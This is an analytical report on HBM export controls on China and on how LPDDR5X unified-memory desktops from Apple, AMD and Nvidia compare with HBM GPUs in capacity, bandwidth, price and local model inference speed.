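Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula argue in AI Frontiers that the United States left several gaps in its HBM policy. One was that companies had too much notice, because the government signaled for nine months that controls were coming and then gave companies another month to comply. Grunewald and Akula want the government to impose future controls with almost no warning, even if allies have less time to agree to them.

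They also see gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment containing any chip made with US technology, which covers nearly all such equipment from outside China. But it exempted companies based in Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries with similar controls. Those companies can still sell China older versions of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chinese manufacturers can use these machines to print finer circuits by exposing each layer several times, although this slows production and causes more defects.

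BIS also left out equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins pieces of silicon by their copper contacts instead of with solder. This makes stacks thinner and allows more connections between layers. Epoch AI lists the machines for aligning, bonding and inspecting the layers as uncontrolled, while equipment for making through-silicon vias is at least partly controlled. The gap looks more important since the announcement of Huawei's five-layer design, which relies on hybrid bonding. Besi, a leading maker of the machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

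Another gap is that BIS did not put CXMT itself on the Entity List. A listing would have required US suppliers to get licenses that are hard to obtain. Grunewald and Akula blame Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. They cite an analysis suggesting that CXMT already has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, so listing it now would take time to have an effect.

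The price difference between China and elsewhere also encourages smuggling, on a scale that nobody has reliably measured.

Two of Grunewald and Akula's recommendations conflict. Acting without warning would prevent stockpiling, but the United States needs Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own equipment makers, and surprising those governments could make that harder. The gap in equipment controls will probably matter more from now on, because the stockpile is nearly gone and China's future supply increasingly depends on what its own factories can make.

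### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

A common objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own industry faster, and CXMT's HBM offers some support for this. Reuters' sources said the company was going ahead with HBM despite low yields because Chinese chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory. They also expected its HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents. Few customers would choose a slower, more expensive product in an open market, and Wang and colleagues think Chinese designers would still prefer foreign HBM if they could get it. CXMT therefore gains customers it would struggle to win without the control, and producing for them gives it practice.

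However, other causes were already at work. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and a state investment fund set up in May of that year put $2 billion into the company. The worldwide memory shortage has since made CXMT much richer. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier, according to Chen. In *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, a report in the trade publication DIGITIMES, Wang (2026) says profits from the shortage give the company more money to expand into HBM.

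The same shortage also gives CXMT a reason to delay HBM. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary DRAM is more profitable for CXMT and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. At the end of 2025, the company used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, and its IPO prospectus did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect government pressure to help raise the number of HBM wafers to 100,000 a month in 2028, which would increase CXMT's share of global HBM wafer supply from 1% in 2025 to 12%.

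The control can limit Chinese AI chips now and still help CXMT later. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM by 2028 as Huawei can get from Chinese producers, down from 73 times in 2026. But it expects Nvidia's chips to improve so much faster than Huawei's that Huawei, relying on Chinese HBM, would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If that forecast is right, faster Chinese HBM production would weaken the control but leave Huawei far behind Nvidia.

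### Scarcity and its causes

Prices give the most vivid evidence that HBM is scarce in China. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, November 2026) cites a Shenzhen chip broker who told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per GB, or $360 for a 24 GB stack and $540 for a 36 GB stack, so the broker's price is 7 to 11 times as high. It is one person's figure, though, and TechRadar criticized The Information's report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes.

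Other signs support this. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, according to the same report. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%, which Reuters linked to memory costs.

None of this shows that the control caused the scarcity. Almost a year after the control took effect, a unit still sold for several hundred dollars. The price rose sharply in the second year, as the Chinese stockpile ran down, but memory prices were also rising around the world. Even Nvidia plans to put less memory in a future flagship chip than it had intended, according to Epoch AI.

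Comparing prices inside and outside China is more revealing, because a worldwide shortage raises prices everywhere, whereas the control should raise them mainly in China. Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers who buy HBM unofficially can pay several times more, which is the kind of difference the control would produce. China's position in trade talks also suggests that the control matters. In 2025, it asked the United States to relax the HBM restrictions. Patel and colleagues note that it did not ask for more access to the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC or to lithography machines.

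Samsung's sales are the clearest evidence that the control stopped trade that would otherwise have continued. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western makers of AI chips, so it had the stock and the motive to supply China, and it shipped 7 million stacks there in the last month that such sales were legal.

It is less certain how much that trade would have added to Chinese output in 2026. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM, compared with more than 5 million if it had HBM for every processor. Five million chips would need 40 million stacks, or 640 million GB. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world will produce about 3.2 billion GB of HBM in 2026, so Huawei would have needed a fifth of it. Samsung now has other customers for its HBM, and Huawei would have had to outbid them. The control has probably reduced the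 number of Ascends with HBM, but by much less than the 4.7 million the forecast implies.

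## How Apple and AMD machines reach large capacity with LPDDR5X

Huawei may have turned to slower memory because it couldn't get enough HBM. Apple and AMD wanted to fit a large AI model in a desktop computer that costs thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands. LPDDR lets them do this, but at lower speed. With enough LPDDR packages around the processor, a machine can have several times as much memory as a graphics card and still read it faster than an ordinary PC reads its main memory.

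### Bus width and data rate

A machine's memory bandwidth, like that of a single package, is the number of data connections times the speed of each. Manufacturers give the number of connections as the bus width, in bits, and the speed as the data rate, in millions of transfers per second (MT/s).

bandwidth in GB/s = bus width in bits × data rate in MT/s ÷ 8,000

The 8,000 converts bits to bytes and millions to billions.

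Strix Halo is AMD's code name for the processors it sells as Ryzen AI Max. AMD lists a 256-bit bus and a maximum data rate of 8,000 MT/s for the top model, the Ryzen AI Max+ 395. The formula gives a bandwidth of 256 GB/s, which matches AMD's figure for the Ryzen AI Halo, its own small desktop computer with this chip.

A typical desktop PC has a 128-bit bus to its DDR5 modules and gets about 102 GB/s at 6,400 MT/s. Strix Halo has twice as many connections, each 25% faster, so its bandwidth is 2.5 times as high. Part of the extra speed comes from soldering the memory, because short wires with no socket make a high data rate easier to reach. The owner can't add memory later, though.

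AMD's latest successor to Strix Halo, code-named Gorgon Halo, keeps the 256-bit bus and raises the data rate to 8,533 MT/s, according to AMD's specifications. This increases bandwidth by about 7%, to 273 GB/s. Some buyers won't notice a gain, because several computer makers were already running the memory in their Strix Halo machines at 8,533 MT/s, as Killian notes in *AMD Ryzen AI MAX+ 495 Leaks*.

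Apple gives memory bandwidth but not bus width or data rate, so those have to be inferred from the bandwidth. iClarified's *M5 Max and M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026), a comparison of Apple's desktop computers, lists the M5 Max at 614 GB/s with 40 GPU cores and 460 GB/s with 32. At 9,600 MT/s, a standard LPDDR5X speed, a 512-bit bus gives 614.4 GB/s and a 384-bit bus gives 460.8 GB/s. Apple therefore seems to leave a quarter of the memory connections unused in the cheaper version. The older M4 Max's bandwidths, 546 and 410 GB/s, fit the same two widths at 8,533 MT/s.

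A 768-bit bus at 6,400 MT/s would also give 614.4 GB/s, so the arithmetic isn't conclusive. But that design is unlikely because 6,400 MT/s is the top speed of plain LPDDR5. Apple would have had to return to an older memory type than the M4 Max used while making the bus 50% wider.

Apple (2026) builds the M5 Ultra by joining two M5 Max chips with a connection called UltraFusion. Each chip has its own memory bus, and together the buses are 1,024 bits wide and provide 1,229 GB/s, which Apple rounds to 1.2 TB/s. The connection between the chips must also be fast, because a GPU core on one chip often needs data from memory attached to the other. Apple lists its bandwidth as more than 4.4 TB/s, about seven times the bandwidth between each M5 Max and its own memory. Software can then treat the two chips as one processor with one pool of memory.

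### From the M1 Ultra to the M5 Ultra

Apple has used this doubling since the M1 Ultra in 2022, which had up to 128 GB of memory and 800 GB/s of bandwidth. The M2 Ultra of 2023 raised the maximum to 192 GB with the same bandwidth. In March 2025, Apple released the M3 Ultra, with up to 512 GB and 819 GB/s. It skipped the M4 Ultra because the M4 Max lacked the connector needed to join two chips, according to MacRumors' *M5 Ultra Chip Coming to Mac Studio in 2026*.

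A 1,024-bit bus at 6,400 MT/s provides 819.2 GB/s, so Apple probably rounded the figure down for the earlier two chips. Maximum capacity therefore quadrupled in three years while bandwidth stayed the same. In August 2026, the M5 Ultra kept the 512 GB maximum and increased bandwidth by 50%.

### Adding capacity without adding connections

Capacity is the number of memory packages multiplied by the capacity of each. Killian describes a leaked benchmark result from a test machine with AMD's Gorgon Halo, which had eight 24 GB packages from SK Hynix, for a total of 192 GB. On a 256-bit bus, each of the eight packages has 32 connections. The same layout with 16 GB packages gives the 128 GB of Strix Halo, so AMD could offer 50% more memory in Gorgon Halo with almost the same processor and no extra wiring.

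Manufacturers can increase a package's capacity by using more dies or denser ones. The dies in an LPDDR package can share data connections by taking turns. Each extra die adds electrical load to the connection, which makes high speeds harder to reach, but LPDDR5X runs slowly enough to tolerate the load. GDDR7 runs at about three times the speed or more, and its connections generally go to a single die.

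The Mac Studio, Apple's desktop computer for professionals, needed a second chip and denser memory to reach 512 GB. Apple (2026) sells it with up to 128 GB on the M5 Max, so two of those chips would have 256 GB. To double that, Apple has to put twice as much memory behind each connection as it does in the largest M5 Max machine.

### How much of the memory the GPU can use

According to Tom's Hardware, the owner of a Strix Halo machine can reserve part of the shared memory for the GPU alone. The GPU can't have all of it, because the operating system and other programs need memory too.

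The GPU can use up to 112 GB of memory on a 128 GB machine, according to Wccftech's *AMD Pushes Ryzen AI MAX 400 ‘Gorgon Halo’ to 192GB Memory*, and up to 160 GB on the 192 GB successor, according to AMD (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, 112 GB holds at most 224 billion parameters and 160 GB at most 320 billion. AMD advertises models of 200 billion and 300 billion parameters for the two machines, which would leave 12 GB and 10 GB for the key-value cache and other working data. The advertised models therefore fit, but very long documents may use up the remaining memory.

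macOS limits the GPU too. On Macs with a lot of memory the default limit is about three quarters of the total, or 384 GB out of 512 GB, and an administrator can raise it with a command. The limit is a software setting on both kinds of machine, so a unified-memory computer has no fixed amount of GPU memory in the way that a graphics card does.

### Current machines compared

The table compares these computers with Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop for AI developers that also has unified LPDDR5X memory. It also includes two Nvidia products with separate GPU memory, the RTX 5090, which is the company's top graphics card for gamers, and the H200 data-center chip. The June 2026 prices for the first AMD machine and the DGX Spark are from *AMD Tackles NVIDIA's $4679 DGX Spark AI PC* (Mujtaba, 2026). The October price for AMD's newer machine is from *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro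 495* (Lilly, 2026).

| Product | Memory | Bus width (bits) | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (watts) | Price (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | LPDDR5X | 512 | up to 128 | 614 | – | from 2,499 with 36 GB |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | LPDDR5X | 1,024 | up to 512 | 1,229 | – | from 5,499 with 96 GB; 22,299 with 512 GB |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo (Strix Halo) | LPDDR5X | 256 | 128 | 256 | 120 | 3,999 |
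| AMD Ryzen AI Halo (Gorgon Halo) | LPDDR5X | 256 | 192 | 273 | 45–120 | from 7,299 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | LPDDR5X | 256 | 128 | 273 | 140 | 4,679 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 512 | 32 | 1,792 | 575 | 1,999 at launch in 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 6,144 | 141 | 4,800 | up to 700 | no list price |

The bus widths for the two Apple chips were calculated above, and the bandwidths are for the versions with the most GPU cores. Apple doesn't publish a power rating for its chips. The other power figures are for the processor or the card alone, so the RTX 5090's figure excludes the computer it needs to run in.

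Strix Halo and the H200 have similar capacities, but the H200 has almost 19 times the bandwidth. The M5 Ultra comes closest to the faster products, with about two thirds of the bandwidth of an RTX 5090 and sixteen times its capacity. How these differences affect tokens per second depends on the model.

LPDDR's advantage is that it provides more memory per data connection. Dividing capacity by bus width gives 0.5 GB per connection for Strix Halo, about 0.06 GB for the RTX 5090 and about 0.02 GB for the H200. Both Nvidia products use many more connections, which are fast or closely packed, for each gigabyte of memory.

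A machine's price divided by its memory capacity roughly measures what a buyer pays for room to hold a model. It comes to $31 per GB for Strix Halo, $37 for the DGX Spark, $38 for Gorgon Halo and $44 for the 512 GB Mac Studio. The RTX 5090 costs $62 per GB at its launch price, for the card alone. These prices include processors of very different speeds, so the figures are a poor guide to overall value for money.

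Nvidia's DGX Station, a much larger desktop computer, has both about 250 GB of HBM for its GPU and nearly 500 GB of LPDDR5X for its CPU. It went on sale for about $91,100, or $122 per GB of total memory, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

### Why HBM costs more per gigabyte

HBM and LPDDR use the same kind of memory cell, so the difference in cost comes from everything around the cells. Manufacturers usually connect the dies in an LPDDR package with fine wires at their edges, an old and inexpensive method. The vias that connect the dies in an HBM stack are harder to make and take up space that could hold memory cells.

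If each of the twelve bonding steps in an HBM stack succeeds 99% of the time, only about 89% of the stacks work, and each failed stack can waste eleven good dies along with the bad one. An LPDDR package takes fewer difficult steps to make, and a faulty one costs less to throw away. Phone makers also buy LPDDR, which spreads its design cost over about a billion phones a year.

HBM also needs more silicon per bit. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. Wang and colleagues give a similar ratio for CXMT, although CXMT's low HBM yield accounts for part of it.

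Memory makers rarely publish what large customers pay, but retail prices give an upper limit on the cost of LPDDR. In 2025, Apple charged $4,000 to raise the M3 Ultra from 96 GB to 512 GB, which TechRadar calculates as $9.62 per GB. That price included Apple's profit, so the memory presumably cost Apple less. Epoch AI assumes that HBM costs $15 per GB as a component, before any retail margin. On those figures, LPDDR in a finished Mac was cheaper per GB than HBM bought in bulk.

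At 2026 prices, the same upgrade for the M5 Ultra costs $15,500, or $37.26 per GB, more than twice Epoch AI's figure for HBM. Apple's figure is a retail price during a shortage, while Epoch AI's is an assumption about contracts between large companies, so the gap doesn't show that LPDDR has become more expensive to make than HBM. Still, someone buying a machine with a lot of LPDDR can no longer count on getting that capacity cheaply.

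Besides its cost, HBM is hard to use for large capacities because space beside the processor is limited. Reaching 512 GB would take fifteen 36 GB stacks of HBM3E, nearly twice the eight on Nvidia's Rubin R100. Power is also a problem in a small desktop. At the efficiencies Ma and Patterson report, 128 GB of HBM4 uses about 107 watts, close to the 120 watts AMD allows for the whole Strix Halo processor, while the same amount of LPDDR5 uses about 24 watts.

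### The 2026 memory shortage

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's LPDDR and nearly all its HBM. Both start as DRAM wafers that pass through much the same machines, so a wafer used for HBM can't become memory for phones or PCs. HBM also yields fewer bits per wafer. At Micron's ratio of three to one, the factory capacity used for the 141 GB in a single H200 could produce about 420 GB of ordinary memory, or four fifths of what the largest Mac Studio holds.

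Data centers also compete directly for LPDDR. Nvidia uses LPDDR5X with its Grace server processors, so some of the demand from AI companies is for the same type of memory that Apple and AMD need.

Manufacturers can't quickly shift production between HBM and ordinary DRAM when prices change, because HBM dies have their own design and need extra equipment, and a new factory takes years to build. Over time, though, high prices for ordinary DRAM give manufacturers a reason to shift wafers back to it.

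In March 2026, Apple removed the 512 GB option from the M3 Ultra Mac Studio and raised the price of upgrading from 96 GB to 256 GB by $400, to $2,000, as MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026) reported. Buyers of the 256 GB version had to wait until May. MacRumors thought the global DRAM shortage was the likely cause, and noted that demand for the Mac Studio had risen because people wanted computers to run AI agents at home.

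Apple didn't explain its choice, but at the old prices the 512 GB version was a poor use of scarce memory. Upgrading a machine from 96 GB to 512 GB used another 416 GB and brought in $4,000. With the same memory, Apple could build four more 96 GB machines and sell them for $3,999 each.

By early April, some Macs with extra memory had delivery times of four to five months, and a few days later Apple stopped taking orders for Mac Studios with 128 GB or 256 GB, according to MacRumors. By May, only the 96 GB version of the M3 Ultra was left. In late June, Apple raised the M3 Ultra's starting price from $3,999 to $5,299 and said of memory, "We have never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly." A month later, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, described the market as "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing", according to TechRadar.

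Apple announced the M5 Ultra on August 25 but held back the 512 GB version until late October. It went on sale on October 28 for $22,299, of which $6,799 was for the required version of the chip and $15,500 was for the memory, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). The equivalent M3 Ultra machine had cost $9,499 in 2025. For nearly eight months before the October release, nobody could order a new 512 GB Mac from Apple because of the memory market, not an export rule.

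It is hard to know how much of the increase is Apple's own profit, because Apple doesn't disclose what it pays for memory. The upgrade costs 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, cited by TechRadar, memory costs rose by about 350% in a year, to 4.5 times their earlier level. If Apple's costs rose by a similar amount, it has mostly passed the increase on to buyers. But the IDC figure covers memory in general, and TechRadar got it from another website.

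The shortage has also changed which capacities are good value. In 2025, the step from 96 GB to 256 GB cost $10 per GB, and the step from 256 GB to 512 GB cost slightly less. Now the first step costs $25 per GB and the second about $45. As a result, two 256 GB Mac Studios together cost $21,598, about $700 less than one with 512 GB. TechRadar mentions reports that the densest memory is especially scarce, which would be consistent with the higher price of the second step, because the 512 GB machine needs twice as much memory behind each connection.

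AMD's prices have also risen. An analyst quoted in GamesBeat's *AMD launches new Ryzen processors and Ryzen AI Halo dev platform* called the increase to 192 GB the most important change in the new machine, because capacity determines which models fit. The analyst named price and availability as the open questions. The price, which became known in October, is $3,300 higher than the 128 GB version's was in June. Even at Apple's $45 per GB, the extra 64 GB would account for only about $2,900 of that. The rest could reflect the faster processor or the higher cost of the first 128 GB.

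### Combining several machines

Buyers who need more capacity than one machine offers can connect several. Apple supports this through Thunderbolt 5, a cable connection that lets one Mac read another's memory directly. The cable carries up to 120 gigabits per second, or 15 GB/s, compared with 1,229 GB/s inside an M5 Ultra. Software therefore has to divide the model so that little data crosses between machines. Apple says four Mac Studios can run a model up to three times as fast as one, so even in its own tests, coordinating the machines uses up some of the added computing power.

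Muse Spark Open, a Meta model with 816 billion parameters, needs such a cluster. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, it would take 408 GB and fit in a 512 GB Mac Studio, but TechRadar reports that the 4-bit version takes about 493 GB. Its format, NVFP4, also stores a scaling factor for every sixteen parameters, and developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Loading the model leaves too little memory for the cache and the operating system, and Apple's machine learning team says it can't run on a single machine.

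Meta's instructions cover two Mac Studios with 512 GB each or four with 256 GB each, for a total of 1,024 GB either way. At current prices, the pair costs $44,598 and the four cost $43,196, so it is cheaper to hold this model on more computers with less memory each.

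## What lower bandwidth costs when a model runs

The largest Mac Studio has more than six times as much memory as Nvidia's H100 but little more than a third of its bandwidth. Capacity determines whether a model can run on a machine, and bandwidth largely determines how fast the model answers one user.

### The decode ceiling

In decode, the processor can't produce tokens faster than the memory delivers the weights for each one, so for a single user:

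tokens per second ≤ bandwidth in GB/s ÷ GB of weights read per token

For a dense model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the processor reads 35 GB per token. Strix Halo's 256 GB/s therefore allows at most 7.3 tokens per second, and the M5 Ultra's 1,229 GB/s allows 35. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists the H100's bandwidth as 3,350 GB/s, which allows at most 96 tokens per second.

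Most people read English at around 5 or 6 tokens per second, so even Strix Halo could keep up with someone reading a chat reply. The wait is longer with reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer. If that text is 10,000 tokens long, the delay is at least 23 minutes on Strix Halo, almost 5 minutes on the M5 Ultra and under 2 minutes on the H100.

Strictly, the formula limits passes over the weights, and speculative decoding can get more than one token from a pass. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together. If three predictions are right, the machine has read the large model's weights once for three tokens. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. *BaseRT* (Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann, 2026), a paper on software for running models on Macs, lists the technique as future work because it turns part of decode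 into a batch. The ceilings below assume ordinary decoding, with one token per pass.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suit these machines

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits it takes up about 336 GB, nearly ten times as much as the dense 70-billion-parameter model. But the computer reads only about 18.5 GB per token, roughly half as much as for the dense model. R1's ceiling on the M5 Ultra is 66 tokens per second, compared with 3.7 for a dense model of the same total size.

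| Machine | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling, dense 70B at 4 bits (tokens/s) | Ceiling, DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strix Halo | 128 | 256 | 7.3 | does not fit |
| DGX Spark | 128 | 273 | 7.8 | does not fit |
| M5 Max | 128 | 614 | 18 | does not fit |
| M5 Ultra | 512 | 1,229 | 35 | 66 |
| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 96 | does not fit |
| H200 | 141 | 4,800 | 137 | does not fit |
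| Nvidia B200 | 192 | about 8,000 | 229 | does not fit |

A data center would need five H100s just to hold DeepSeek-R1's weights at this precision, but together they would be much faster than the Mac.

The H100 can read its entire memory 42 times a second, so even a dense model that filled it could run at a good speed. The M5 Ultra can read its memory only 2.4 times a second and Strix Halo only twice, so a dense model that filled either machine would be very slow. If the model uses only one eighteenth of its weights per token, as DeepSeek-R1 does, the ceiling for a full M5 Ultra rises from 2.4 to about 43 tokens per second. Large unified memory would be much less useful for language models if developers still built only dense ones.

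### Which open models fit

Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The leading open models are now too large for these machines. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. Tunguz, an investor, reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) puts Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi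 K3 Inside Claude Code*.

The smaller models in the table come from *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026), a University of Delaware study of the DGX Spark. The study reports how much memory each model's weights take up, which is more than 4 bits per parameter would suggest.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Size at exactly 4 bits (GB) | Actual 4-bit size (GB) | Fits in 128 GB | Fits in 512 GB |
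|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 1,400 | – | no | no |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2,400 | 1,200 | – | no | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 800 | – | no | no |
| Amazon Ergo | 1,100 | 550 | – | no | no |
| Inkling | 975 | 488 | – | no | probably not |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 | 408 | 493 | no | no, once it has working memory |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 336 | – | no | yes |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 118 | 140 | no | yes |
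| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 | 64 | 90 | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 60 | 71 | yes | yes |

Inkling may not fit in 512 GB. Muse Spark Open's 4-bit version takes about 4.8 bits per parameter in practice, and at that rate Inkling would need 589 GB.

Stronger quantization could fit a few more models in memory. At 3.5 bits per parameter, Ergo would take 481 GB, leaving about 31 GB for everything else, and the owner would have to raise macOS's default limit on GPU memory. Kimi K3 would need less than 1.5 bits per parameter to fit, and would probably lose much of its quality.

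Owners of smaller machines can choose from models built for such hardware. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* describes Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as widely respected. Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 14 GB of memory at 4 bits.

A model that fits in memory may still run too slowly to be useful. Mistral Medium 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are about the same size, but Mistral is dense, so it uses all its parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion. Strix Halo has to read 90 GB for each token Mistral generates, so it can produce at most 2.8 tokens per second. Bhimani and colleagues got fewer than 5 tokens per second from Mistral even on two linked Sparks, each reading half the weights at the same time.

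### Reading the prompt

The decode ceiling doesn't apply to prefill, which depends mainly on calculation speed. A model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token, so:

prefill tokens per second ≤ operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

The dense 70-billion-parameter model requires 140 billion operations per token. Willison quotes figures from EXO, which makes software for running models at home: 100 trillion operations per second for the DGX Spark and 26 trillion for Apple's M3 Ultra. These give prefill ceilings of about 710 and 190 tokens per second. An H100, at roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second, could reach 7,100. A prompt of 8,000 tokens, about a dozen pages, would take at least 43 seconds on the M3 Ultra, 11 on the Spark and about 1 on the H100.

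The Spark has a third of the M3 Ultra's bandwidth but can process a prompt almost four times as fast. Which machine finishes first depends on the job. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026) compared an M4 Max Mac with a Strix Halo machine and one built on the GB10, the Spark's processor. In one test, each machine ran gpt-oss-120b to process a 2,048-token prompt on top of 32,768 tokens of earlier text, then generate 1,024 tokens. The GB10 machine finished much sooner than the Mac and used less energy, even though it generated its answer more slowly.

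Apple has since improved prefill much more than decode. In the M5 generation, it added matrix multiplication units, called Neural Accelerators, to every GPU core. In Apple's tests, the M5 Max processed prompts up to 3.9 times as fast as the M4 Max, with only 12% more bandwidth. The M5 Ultra was up to 4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, with 50% more bandwidth. If Apple's claim of 4.3 times the peak AI computing speed applies to EXO's figure, the M5 Ultra reaches about 112 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the Spark.

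Waschkowski and colleagues found the same division on an M5 Pro, a smaller chip in the series. Their software used the new units to process prompts up to 6.4 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models on personal computers. They kept their older code for decode, because faster multiplication doesn't help a processor that is waiting for data from memory.

### Longer contexts

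The context is all the text the model is using, including the prompt, earlier messages and the answer so far. A longer context makes the key-value cache larger, and the model has to read that cache for every token it generates. In Llama 2 7B, a full cache adds 2.1 GB to about 3.4 GB of 4-bit weights, which lowers the maximum decoding speed by almost 40%.

Newer models' caches grow more slowly. Some models share cached values between several parts of the attention mechanism, and some limit many of their layers to recent text. But contexts have also become much longer, since a coding assistant may load tens of thousands of tokens of source code.

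Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of lower bandwidth on speed, in tokens per second, by running dense models of similar size on an M5 Max and an RTX 5090.

| Context (tokens) | M5 Max prefill | M5 Max decode | RTX 5090 prefill | RTX 5090 decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 811 | 23.6 | 2,884 | 49.1 |
| 16K | 686 | 20.3 | 2,657 | 47.0 |
| 32K | 591 | 14.9 | 2,297 | 44.7 |

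When the context grew from 4K to 32K tokens, decode slowed by 37% on the M5 Max and 9% on the RTX 5090. The longer context added about 25 milliseconds per token on the M5 Max and 2 milliseconds on the RTX 5090. That is a ratio of 12 to 1, but the RTX 5090 has only 2.9 times the bandwidth, so bandwidth alone can't explain the difference. The attention calculation, or the software that carries it out, probably accounts for much of the rest.

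The graphics card's weakness is its memory capacity. It couldn't load a 64K context in llama.cpp because the model and the cache had to share 32 GB. The M5 Max ran the same context without trouble.

### Measured decode speeds

The ceilings are useful only if real machines come reasonably close to them, so the table compares them with measured single-user speeds, in tokens per second. "A3B" in a model's name means about 3 billion of its parameters are active.

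| Machine | Model | Bits | Prefill | Decode | Decode ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 16 | 1,248 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 86% |
| DGX Spark | Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 8 | 1,975 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 83% |
| DGX Spark | Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 4 | 1,129 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 89% |
| DGX Spark | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 | – | 29 | 46 | 65% |
| DGX Spark | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 | – | 50 | 91 | 55% |
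| DGX Spark | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | – | 71 | 182 | 39% |
| DGX Spark | gpt-oss-120b | 4 | – | 36 | 107 | 33% |
| M5 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 4 | 497 | 18 | 23 | 80% |
| M5 Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 2,788 | 111 | 205 | 54% |
| M3 Ultra | Llama 2 70B, dense | 4 | – | 14 | 23 | 60% |
| M3 Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | – | 18 | 44 | 41% |

Bhimani and colleagues measured the Spark results using prompts of 128 to 8,192 tokens, averaging 2,670, with answers averaging 256. Waschkowski and colleagues used their own software to measure the M5 Pro's prefill on 2,048 tokens and decode over 128 generated tokens. The M5 Pro ceilings assume a bandwidth of 307 GB/s, half that of the M5 Max. The M3 Ultra figures are weaker evidence because SpecPicks, a hardware comparison site, collected them from other testers.

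The ceilings for the dense models on the Spark use the actual size of the weights. The others use the nominal number of bits per weight, so these ceilings are somewhat too high because the processor reads more data than that number implies.

All the dense models that Bhimani and colleagues tested on the Spark reached 79% to 89% of their ceilings. Better software could add little, because no memory delivers its full rated bandwidth all the time and the processor also has to read the cache and do the arithmetic. In an older test, according to Verdict Reviews, the research group LMSYS got 2.7 tokens per second on a Spark from Llama 3.1 70B at 8 bits, or 69% of the ceiling of 3.9.

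Mixture-of-experts models fall much further short of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, and the relative gap widens as the weights get smaller. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the Spark, reading the active weights should take about 22 milliseconds per token at 16 bits, 11 at 8 bits and 5.5 at 4 bits. The measured times were 34, 20 and 14 milliseconds. The remaining 8 to 12 milliseconds went to other work, such as choosing experts, handling the cache and starting thousands of small calculations. Quantization shrinks the weights but does little to reduce that work.

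Even so, the mixture-of-experts models are far faster in absolute terms. On the M5 Pro, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced tokens six times as fast as the dense Qwen3.6-27B, although it has more total parameters.

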